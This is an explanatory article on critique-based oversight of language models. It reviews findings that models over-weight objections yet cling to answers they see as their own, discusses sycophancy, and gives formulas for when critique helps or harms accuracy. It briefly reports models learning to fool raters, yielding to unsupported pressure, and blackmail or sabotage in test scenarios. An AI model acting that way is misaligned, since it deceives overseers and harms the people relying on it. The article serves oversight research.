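# Asymmetric Sensitivity to Criticism in Language Models, and What It Does to Oversight by Critique

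## How critiques are used to oversee AI systems

Overseeing an AI system means checking and correcting its outputs, either before someone acts on them or during the training that shapes later ones. In one common method, a reviewer reads an answer and writes down what seems wrong with it. The author may then revise the answer, a developer may train a model on the corrected version, or a judge may use the criticism to decide whether to accept the answer. Any procedure of this kind is a critique pipeline. Language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can fill every role in it, and a model may review its own work.

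This kind of pipeline improves answers only if the reader of a criticism gives it the right weight, which language models have trouble doing. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming et al., 2025) found that models lost too much confidence in an answer when an adviser disagreed, and held to it too firmly when they could see it was their own. Developers use critiques anyway, because a flaw is often much easier to see once someone has pointed it out.

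### Why overseers want critiques

Much of language model training depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If the raters miss a flaw, training rewards it. Raters miss more flaws on harder tasks, and a model may learn to write answers that look good to them but are wrong. Research on how to solve this problem is called scalable oversight.

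Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model should help raters by criticising the answers they rate. Their case depends on the assumption that the criticism is easier to judge than the answer. For example, a rater would have to read a whole text to find out whether a summary leaves out something important, but a rater given the critique "the summary never mentions that the story takes place in a video game" only has to check that claim.

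Researchers at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people find faults in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Labelers wrote down every fault they could find, some unaided and others with up to eight of these critiques to read. The aided labelers found about 50% more faults. To check whether they were simply accepting the complaints they were shown, the researchers also had some writers deliberately hide a flaw in a summary and record it. Aided labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time and unaided labelers 27%. The same writers judged 71% of the aided labelers' critiques valid, against 73% of the unaided labelers'. So the help led labelers to more real flaws without noticeably raising the share of invalid critiques. But more than a quarter of the critiques in both groups were invalid, and a procedure that acted on all of them would often have acted on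 a bad objection.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. The model caught more bugs than the experienced contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors who worked from the model's comments and removed the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

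That last result depends on people who could tell a real bug from an invented one, which makes the argument for critiques weaker than it first looks. A reviewer can sometimes confirm a real bug just by running the program on the input that breaks it, but may have to understand the program to dismiss an invented one, which is the work the critique was supposed to save. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes an obscure claim.

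### What happens to the criticism

In the simplest arrangement, the criticism goes back to the model that wrote the answer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) uses a minimal version. One model answers a question. A reviewer, which may be a second model or the same one, sees the question and the answer but not the correct solution, and either accepts the answer or rejects it with a written critique. After a rejection, the first model receives its answer and the critique and writes one revision, which becomes the final answer. Saunders and colleagues had earlier asked models to critique and revise their own summaries. Larger models improved their summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only when the model first wrote several critiques and kept the one it scored as most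 helpful.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every pull request (a proposed change to a body of code) inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 external ones a day. The team argues that writing a correct change takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed checks. Code authors alter their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the reviewer and the author are the same underlying model. This measure, uptake, is the share of critiques after which the answer changes. It suggests that authors find the comments worth acting on, though they can also act on a bad comment. To limit false alarms, the team accepted that the reviewer would miss some real bugs. They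 consider a comment worth showing only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm.

*Turing Agent* (2026) reports that AI systems for mathematical research also increasingly work in rounds of proof, critique and revision. OSVerify, a system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), adds a check on the critique before it reaches the author. One agent goes through a solution piece by piece and proposes errors, and a second agent classifies each one as not real, minor or substantial. The reasoning is again that errors are easier to confirm than to find.

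A developer can also keep the revised answers and train a model on them. The best-known method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used since 2023 and in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers using written principles. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training responses and to rank possible responses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. As the last step in preparing these conversations, Claude reviewed each one alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. The researchers then put the trained models into fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Leaving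 out the final rewrite raised the rate of misconduct from 1% to 19%. Anthropic says in a shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, that the processes it set up against such misconduct have since become standard at the company.

The experiment is good evidence that revision can improve training data. But a bad revision does more harm in a training set than in a single conversation, because the model learns to imitate it.

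The criticism can also go to a judge, who decides whether the answer is right or which of two answers is better. The best-known version of this idea is *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). They worried that a critique may be wrong in a way the human cannot see, and that a reply to the critique may be wrong too, so they proposed letting two AI systems keep answering each other. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

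Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may well change sides after each statement, so Irving and colleagues end the debate when one debater sees no further way to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide.

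Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A fast algorithm that can only check a supplied answer can settle the problems in the class NP. Judging a debate between two perfect players, with a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, lets the same kind of algorithm settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be much larger. They offer this result as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge applies a fixed rule to their statements without error. With real judges, the proposal depends on what they call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as a question for experiment.

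*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes critiques of critiques. Each new level replaces grading one answer with comparing two judgements, which people tend to do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as a contest judged by either a human or a model weaker than the debaters. When the judge is a model, how it responds to objections becomes part of the method.

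### How far an objection should move an answer

In all these arrangements, a model at some point has an answer and an objection to it, and must decide how much to change its judgment of the answer. It has to accept a correct objection and reject a mistaken one, usually without knowing which kind it has.

Suppose a model is asked which of these cities is farthest north: Madrid, New York or Rome. It correctly answers Rome, which is at about 41.9 degrees, compared with 40.7 for New York and 40.4 for Madrid. A reviewer then objects that New York has much colder winters and must therefore be farther north. The winters are colder, but New York is not farther north. If the model changes its answer to New York, it has made a flip, which is any change from the first answer to a different final answer. This flip is a harmful revision because the first answer was correct and the final one is wrong.

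If the model had first answered New York, then changed to Rome after the reviewer quoted the three latitudes, that would be a beneficial revision, from wrong to correct. A change from New York to Madrid would also be a flip, but the answer would still be wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) defines the two main terms as rates. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct. The two rates therefore come from different questions, and the ones a model first got wrong are probably harder.

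Whether a model should change its answer in response to a critique depends partly on how confident it was. Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being correct. Kumaran and colleagues compute it from the scores the model gives to each possible answer before it writes one. Qu and colleagues ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, but do not treat the rating as a probability. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often its answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

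With calibrated confidence, Bayes' rule says how far a bare objection should move the model. Let c be its confidence in the first answer, f the share of correct answers to which the reviewer objects, and d the share of wrong answers to which the reviewer objects. After an objection, confidence in the first answer should be

c × f / (c × f + (1 − c) × d)

Suppose the model is 80% confident in Rome, and the reviewer objects to 30% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. After an objection, confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and the model should still answer Rome. If the reviewer objected to only 5% of correct answers and still 70% of wrong ones, confidence should fall to about 22%, and Rome would probably be wrong. If the reviewer objects to everything, confidence should stay at 80%.

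The last case is common in practice, since many pipelines simply instruct a model to find faults. Saunders and colleagues had their model critique even perfect answers, and used separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was good. When a model has to write a critique, only the critique's content can be evidence of a flaw. If the content settles the question, as the latitudes do here, the reviewer's record hardly counts.

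Kumaran and colleagues judge models by the same rule, simplified for questions with two options and an adviser whose accuracy is stated. A model whose confidence fell from 80% to 40% when the rule gives 63% would be overweighting the objection. If its confidence rose from 80% to 90% only because the transcript showed "Rome" as its own earlier answer, it would have own-answer bias.

Sycophancy is different, although it often produces the same change of answer. A sycophantic model shifts its answer towards what the other party seems to want, without new evidence. For example, a user writes "Are you sure? I think it's New York" without giving a reason, and the model agrees. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of a correct answer under such pressure "unsupported yielding" and distinguishes it from "rational updating", in which a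 model corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence.

It is debatable how much of this behaviour comes from a wish to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models in one condition that the user would see their answer and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief biased the answers by a similar amount in both. They conclude that the bias comes mostly from giving an unsupported claim too much weight, regardless of who will see the answer. If they are right, sycophancy and the overweighting of objections are more closely related than their names suggest.

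Shapira and colleagues also judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, which can give a different verdict from judging by results. Suppose the model had first said New York, and the user had replied, again with no reason, "I think it's Rome". A switch to Rome counts as a beneficial revision, and an operator who counts only correct final answers will give the model credit for it, even though the model had no better grounds than it had for the harmful switch above.

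An operator also can't fix the problem by training a model only to resist criticism. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training a model only to resist wrong answers destroyed its ability to accept right ones. Asked whether Rome or New York is farther north, such a model would keep the correct answer, Rome, when a reviewer argued that New York has colder winters. But if it had answered New York, it would probably also keep that answer after a reviewer quoted the latitudes.

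## The two biases, and how they were separated

A model may drop its answer after an objection because it gives objections too much weight, or because it was unsure of the answer all along. A model that keeps its answer may have judged the objection well, or may be keeping the answer only because it already gave it. An overseer can't tell which of these happened from the final answers alone. Kumaran and colleagues found a way to tell. Unlike a person, a language model has no memory beyond the text it is given, so they could ask a question, record the answer and the model's confidence in it, and then ask again with the answer deleted from the conversation.

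Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors posted the study as a preprint in July 2025 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, with the same two main findings.

### The two-turn design

Most of the preprint's results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. It answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers set the wrong option 50% above or below the correct one, aiming for the model to get about 75% of the questions right.

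A second prompt repeated the question and introduced an adviser, supposedly another language model trained on the same data. The model could see its first answer in half of the conversations, and in the other half the answer was replaced with "xx". The adviser gave the same answer as the model, the opposite answer, or none. The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The model gave a final answer to every question under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

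The researchers invented the adviser and wrote its answers to fit each condition, so advice labelled 90% accurate was right no more often than advice labelled 60% accurate. The design can show how a model weighs a stated reliability, but not how often following advice does harm in practice, because the opposing advice contradicted every first answer, right or wrong.

The researchers measured confidence by converting the model's scores for "a" and "b" into probabilities. The raw scores gave probabilities that were too extreme, so the researchers first divided the scores by 3.3, a constant they had chosen on 40,000 other questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. They then tracked the model's confidence in the option it chose first, even when it later switched to the other.

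Conversations with a hidden answer and no advice served as the baseline. They give the model no new information, so any change of answer comes from random sampling or from small effects of the prompt's wording.

### How often the model changed its answer

Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of conversations when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. After opposing advice alone, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

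When the model could see its answer, it changed it only after opposing advice. When the answer was hidden, the model still almost never changed it after agreeing advice, so the 32.5% average implies that it changed about 12% of its answers when given no advice. It was presumably unsure of those answers, and seeing them in the transcript was enough to make it keep them all.

The confidence scores moved in the same direction. Across all conditions, a visible first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the own-answer bias, which Kumaran and colleagues call choice-supportive bias. Psychologists generally use that term slightly differently, for the habit of crediting an option with good qualities after choosing it. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) and Zhuang's *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive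 Biased Evaluators* (2025) apply the term to language models in that older sense. In Zhuang's paper, the bias grew when the models perceived that they were in control.

### How far advice should have moved it

A model that changes 85% of its answers after opposing advice might be right to do so if the advice is accurate enough. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the model with an ideal observer, a hypothetical reader who starts from the model's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. When a question has two options, the adviser's stated accuracy determines how often they object. An adviser who is right 70% of the time objects to 30% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones.

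When the answer was hidden, confidence fell by 2.58 times the ideal amount after opposing advice and rose by 1.1 times the ideal amount after agreeing advice. When the answer was visible, the researchers subtracted the average increase in confidence from seeing it, and confidence still fell by twice the ideal amount after opposing advice.

Under Bayes' rule, the model should change its answer if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy and keep it otherwise. With the answer hidden, Gemma's cut-offs were far higher than this. It changed its answer half the time at a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser was 50% accurate, 0.92 at 60% and 0.96 at 70%. As confidence rose past each cut-off, the model shifted abruptly from changing its answer nearly every time to rarely changing it. The 50% case is the clearest departure from Bayes' rule, because advice no more accurate than a coin toss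 provides no evidence.

The 2.58 is an average, and it can't hold for every adviser. If a model is 80% confident and a 90% accurate adviser disagrees, confidence should fall by 0.49. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it below zero. The ratio must be smaller for good advisers and larger for poor ones, and it is undefined for a 50% accurate adviser because the ideal change is zero. The preprint says that the figure covers all accuracy levels but doesn't explain how the 50% case was handled.

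Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger Gemma 3 27B and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how far, on average, each model's final confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) the ideal.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | +0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Visible | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
| Same | Hidden | +0.051 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
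| Same | Visible | +0.090 | +0.069 | +0.047 |
| Opposite | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposite | Visible | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |

All three models were overconfident when they saw their answer and got no advice, and badly underconfident when they got opposing advice on an answer they could not see. They differed when they saw their answer and got opposing advice, so that both biases applied. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was then almost exactly right on average, although it had overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 3.4, more than the smaller model had. GPT-4o's confidence was still far too low. It changed its answer after opposing advice in 83.8% of conversations even when it could see the answer, compared with 87.9% when it could not.

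However, GPT-4o already scored 0.154 below the ideal in the baseline, where it received no advice, so the adviser may not have caused all of its later underconfidence.

The researchers also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. After opposing advice, it changed 81.8% of hidden answers and 36.2% of visible ones. OpenAI did not give access to the model's scores, so the researchers could not compare it with the ideal observer. Some of o1-preview's tendency to keep its visible answers may also be reasonable, because a visible answer is evidence of what its earlier reasoning concluded. Gemma had to answer immediately, so it could learn much less from seeing its answer.

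DeepSeek 7B did not respond sensibly to advice. It changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with that answer than when the advice opposed it, and the researchers did not study the model further.

### One objection, worked through

In a version of the previous section's question with only two options, Rome and New York, a model says that Rome is farther north and is 80% confident. An adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% says New York. As in the earlier example, the model's confidence should fall to about 0.63, a drop of 0.17, and it should still answer Rome.

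If the model cannot see its first answer, its confidence falls by 2.58 times the ideal amount, or about 0.43. This leaves its confidence at 0.37, and it changes its answer to New York, a harmful revision. If the model can see its first answer, its confidence falls by twice the ideal amount, to about 0.46, but the own-answer bias adds 0.21. Its confidence ends at 0.67, and it keeps Rome. This example applies averages from a large set of conversations to a single one, so it illustrates the two biases but does not predict what a given model would do.

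The model's result of 0.67 is close to the ideal 0.63 only because two large errors in opposite directions nearly cancel, which depends on the numbers in this example. The model doubles the ideal fall and adds a lift of 0.21, so the two biases cancel fully only when the ideal fall is 0.21. The model ends up too sure of its answer when the ideal fall is smaller than that, and not sure enough when it is larger.

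If the model is 55% confident and a 60% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 45% and it should change its answer. On the same averages, its confidence ends at 56% and it keeps its answer. If the model is 93% confident and the adviser is 90% accurate, its confidence should fall to 60% and it should keep its answer, but its confidence ends at 47% and it changes its answer. So a model's final confidence can look right on average, as Gemma 3 27B's did, even though the model makes both kinds of mistake.

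Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured a cancellation of this kind in a different setting. They asked models how likely an outcome was, given some evidence, and compared the replies with what Bayes' rule implied from the models' own estimates. Then they added that the user believed in the outcome. The user's opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's error by 0.097 where the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and lowered it by 0.104 where the model had underreacted. Over all cases the error changed by only −0.012, so a developer who saw only that figure would conclude that the user's opinion made no difference.

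### Why a visible answer holds the model

Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest explanation of the own-answer bias, that the model copies whatever answer is in the transcript without rereading the question. They used a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and in some conversations replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it was clearly reading the question, and blind copying can't fully explain the bias. Copying may still contribute, because Gemma left about a quarter of the planted errors in place.

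The bias might also arise because models give more weight to what is written in the prompt than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all of their latitudes into the prompt, so that both the evidence and the first answer were there. The bias remained, with the model changing 33.2% of hidden answers and 17.2% of visible ones. This gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 19 in the main experiment, but the preprint contradicts itself on whether the bias was weaker here.

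In the last test, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of conversations when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This difference was not statistically significant, so the own-answer bias no longer appeared. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a tendency to stay consistent with its own answers rather than to keep any answer it sees first.

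This is their best evidence that authorship matters, and it makes hiding or relabelling a draft an obvious fix to try. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which the original prompt had not said about the model's own answer. That warning could weaken an answer's influence regardless of who wrote it, and the experiment has no condition that separates the warning from the change of author. Later work supports the authorship explanation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

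### Whether this is more than sycophancy

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy cannot explain their results, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as much as disagreement, and the model they tested overweighted only disagreement. It also changed its answer less often when it was confident and much less often when it could see that answer.

The point about agreement is weaker than it looks, because confidence has more room to fall than to rise. At 80% confidence and with a 70% accurate adviser, agreement should raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.90. Even a jump to complete certainty would be only 1.9 times the ideal rise, while a drop to zero after disagreement would be almost five times the ideal fall. This difference in room may explain some of the gap between 2.58 and 1.1. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since 1.1 is well below the maximum of 1.9 in this example,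 and a model biased toward agreeing with its adviser would probably raise its confidence more.

Greater resistance to criticism at high confidence also does little to rule out sycophancy, because a sycophantic model could easily give way more readily when it is less confident.

The effect of the visible answer is much harder to explain as sycophancy. The adviser says the same thing with the same stated accuracy whether or not the model can see its first answer, so sycophancy should have the same effect in both cases. Yet opposing advice changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Something else must make the model less likely to change an answer it can see, and it works against sycophancy.

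The overweighting of objections could still be sycophancy, directed at another model instead of the user. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, and propose testing models that never had such training. But in the work by Shapira and colleagues in the previous section, models relied on a false claim about equally whether or not they expected the user to see the answer, which is evidence against this explanation.

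Atwell and colleagues compared how far models shifted towards an opinion when the user held it and when a named third person did. For GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the total shift occurred even when the opinion was the third person's. The small Llama 3.2 3B shifted only when the user held the opinion. The share of a model's yielding that is sycophancy therefore seems to vary a good deal between models. An operator who needs to know that share would have to run this comparison on the model in question, with the reviewer as the third person.

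### Doubt and difficulty

The latitude experiment used short factual questions, models from 2024 and 2025, and advisers who gave no reasons. A written critique gives reasons, some of which a model can check. Two later studies pressured newer models on harder questions, and both found that much of the yielding happens when the model had no firm answer to begin with.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty by asking the same multiple-choice question many times, 50 times for GPT-5.4 and 100 times for six open models. From the share p of samples that chose each option, they computed the entropy,

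H = −Σ p × log₂ p

which is 0 when a model always picks the same option and 1 when it splits evenly between two. They then gave the model a shorter version of the question, let it answer, and offered one new option, which was always wrong. The basic prompt only asked the model to consider the alternative and make a final decision.

On economics questions, the models switched to the new option in 10.1% of cases when their entropy was zero and in 37.6% when it was above zero. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%. GPT-5.4's switching rate rose from 5.5% to 21.9% on economics but only from 16.6% to 18.1% on diagnosis, and Olmo 3.1 32B did not switch more often on business questions when its entropy was higher. Models also switched more often when the wrong option was plausible, and generally more often when the prompt attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior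 economists.

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy pure sycophancy and other switching uncertainty-driven conformity. The first label is too strong. Their basic prompt doesn't express anyone's opinion, so the model has no one to please, and overweighting of objections would describe the behaviour at least as well. A model can also be consistently wrong. If the wrong answer it would normally choose was missing from the shorter question and then added back as the new option, switching would only return the model to that answer.

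The second label covers behaviour that may be reasonable. The ideal observer also changes its answer more readily when it starts out unsure, so a rise in switching with uncertainty does not by itself show a bias. Guo and colleagues don't say how much a suggestion of unknown reliability should count, which they would need to do to identify a bias. Their results do show that a raw rate of changed answers fails to distinguish models that abandon what they know from models that didn't know the answer to begin with.

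Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, examined the same distinction by varying how hard the user's claim was to check. Eight current models answered questions, and a scripted user then pushed a wrong answer three times. On common facts and simple clinical facts, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a single clue refuted the user's answer and 48.0% when refuting it required combining 12 or 16 clues.

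The researchers then divided the harder puzzle questions by whether a model could usually solve them without pressure. Models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations about questions they could usually solve and in 35.5% of those about questions they could not. With reasoning at the maximum setting, the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, solved nearly all of these puzzles and never adopted the user's answer.

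The 85% from the latitude experiment does not carry over to these models. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the models in Yang and colleagues' conversations could always see their first answers, and the user gave no accuracy figure. But even the 39.2% for visible answers is far above current models' rate on facts they know, and close to their rate on puzzles they cannot solve. This remaining weakness matters because overseers most want critiques on problems where neither they nor the model can easily tell who is right.

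### What a model's confidence measures

The comparison with an ideal observer is only as accurate as the estimate of the model's initial confidence. Kumaran and colleagues took that estimate from the model's output scores. Many pipelines don't have access to those scores and use the model's stated confidence instead.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how informative such a reply is. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to keep it and give it to a user, or to withhold it and say "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted whether the answer was correct with how well it predicted whether the model would keep it. The measure for correctness was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.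 The measure for the model's choice compared kept and withheld answers in the same way. A value of 0.5 means that the rating is no better than guessing.

Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. In models that answer without reasoning first, the output scores showed almost no such gap. These scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better than numerical ratings did (0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68). When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the output scores could account for, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but did not reliably predict whether the answer was right.

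This supports the choice of output scores in the 2025 experiment and suggests where the own-answer bias might come from. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before any mention of a choice to keep or withhold the answer. The classifiers predicted that later choice at 0.94 and correctness at only 0.66. Activity at the end of the question, before the model had answered, predicted the choice at only 0.68. So most of the model's readiness to stand by an answer seems to form after it answers. But Kumaran did not compare visible with hidden answers, so the connection to the own-answer bias is still a guess.

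An operator whose pipeline sends objections back to the model only when the model reports low confidence will tend to protect its high-confidence answers from correction, including the wrong ones.

Output scores are an unreliable measure of confidence for models that reason before answering. Their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, and by the time they write the final letter, the scores often indicate near-certainty. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two measures for such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than output scores did. The ideal-observer test is therefore hard to repeat on most of the models that companies now use as reviewers. Repeated sampling, as Guo and colleagues did it, is one substitute, but it requires 50 or 100 answers to every question.

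## Measuring whether a critique corrects an answer or only flips it

An operator who can't measure a model's confidence can still measure how a critique pipeline changes the model's answers. This requires a fixed test of correctness, such as questions with known answers or unit tests for a program, and a record of each answer before and after the critique.

Total accuracy before and after a critique shows only the net effect of harmful and beneficial revisions. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this loss could come from eight harmful revisions and no beneficial ones, or from 17 harmful revisions and nine beneficial ones. In the second case, GPT-4 would have corrected all nine of its original errors, and its only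 mistakes would have been changing correct answers to wrong ones.

### The procedure

1. Have the author (the model whose work is under review) answer every question several times, and mark each first answer right or wrong before the reviewer sees it.
2. Run the critique. Record whether the reviewer objected, what it wrote and what the author finally answered, and mark the final answer by the same rule as the first.
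3. Replay a matched control, which is the same conversation with only the objection removed.
4. Split the changes by whether the first answer was right. This gives the harmful and beneficial revision rates, for the critique and for the control.
5. Report uptake next to those rates, never in place of them.

One reply per question is too few to measure how often a model gives way to a critique, because giving way is often the less likely outcome. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) took 20 samples of each reply. If a model drops its answer in 20% of samples, its most likely reply still keeps the answer, and a test that records only that reply will show no effect.

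### The accounting formula

Let A be the share of first answers that are correct. The reviewer objects to a share f of the correct answers, and the author ruins a share d of those. The reviewer also objects to a share r of the wrong answers, and the author repairs a share g of those. (The letter f has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for confidence, but r now stands for what that formula called d.) If the author leaves accepted answers alone, then

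final accuracy = A × (1 − f × d) + (1 − A) × r × g

The harmful revision rate is f × d, and the beneficial revision rate is r × g. For example, a reviewer might object to 20% of correct answers (f = 0.2) and 60% of wrong ones (r = 0.6), and the author might change its answer after half of the objections in each case (d = g = 0.5), always from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows the results on 100 questions for a weak author and a strong one.

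| | A = 0.5 | A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 50 | 90 |
| Correct answers the reviewer rejects | 10 | 18 |
| Harmful revisions | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong first answers | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer rejects | 30 | 6 |
| Beneficial revisions | 15 | 3 |
| Correct final answers | 60 | 84 |

The same reviewer raises the weak author's accuracy by 10 points and lowers the strong author's by 6. Uptake is 50% for both, so an operator who tracked only uptake could not tell which pipeline the reviewer improves and which it harms. OpenAI's 52.7% figure for its code reviewer has the same limitation.

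The reviewer breaks even when the beneficial revisions equal the harmful ones, which happens when

A / (1 − A) = (r × g) / (f × d)

In this example the right-hand side is 3, so the reviewer helps any author below 75% accuracy and harms any author above it.

A stronger author needs a more precise reviewer because it makes fewer errors and gives more correct answers that the reviewer could reject by mistake. Three quarters of the objections to the weak author are justified, but only a quarter of those to the strong one, even though the reviewer behaves the same way with both. With the other rates unchanged, the reviewer would have to cut its false rejections from 20% of correct answers to 6.7% to break even at 90% accuracy, and to 3.2% at 95%. Reitich adds that at 95%, even a pipeline that repaired every wrong answer would lose accuracy if its harmful revision rate were above 1 in 19.

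The other rates will probably change when an operator upgrades the author. A stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to spot and repair, which would lower r and g, and the model may also be better at dismissing bad objections, which would lower d. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama's. Starting accuracy explains only part of this difference, because the harmful revision rate also differed, at 27.2% for Llama and 5.8% for Mistral.

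The rates also depend on how difficult the problems are. Reitich estimated them from one set of problems and used them to predict Mistral's accuracy on another. The prediction was off by 0.8 points on average when both sets had the same mix of difficulty, and by 7.1 points when all the new problems came from a single difficulty level. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points. An operator who tests a pipeline on routine cases therefore can't assume that the result holds for hard ones.

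Finding errors and repairing them should also be measured separately. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for a system that checks a model's factual claims. If the checker flags a wrong claim without supplying the right value, the model has to guess again, and for an obscure fact it never learned, g is close to zero. In that case, a better detector raises r without improving accuracy. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, apply the formula to a model that reopens its answers whenever its own confidence is low. With no outside reviewer, f and r depend on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

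More rounds of critique don't help when an author's accuracy starts above the break-even point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy approaches the break-even value, r × g / (r × g + f × d), whether it starts above or below it. With the figures above, that value is 75%. Over three rounds, an author that begins at 50% climbs to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, while one that begins at 90% falls to 84%, 80.4% and 78.2%.

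### Why the control matters

A model may change its answer simply because someone asked again. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 80% of samples, and its second answer is a fresh sample that ignores the first. One answer will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time, even if no one objects to the first. Wrong first answers will become right 80% of the time, and right ones will become wrong 20% of the time. The beneficial revision rate is then four times the harmful one, and an observer might credit the reviewer, although accuracy is 80% both times.

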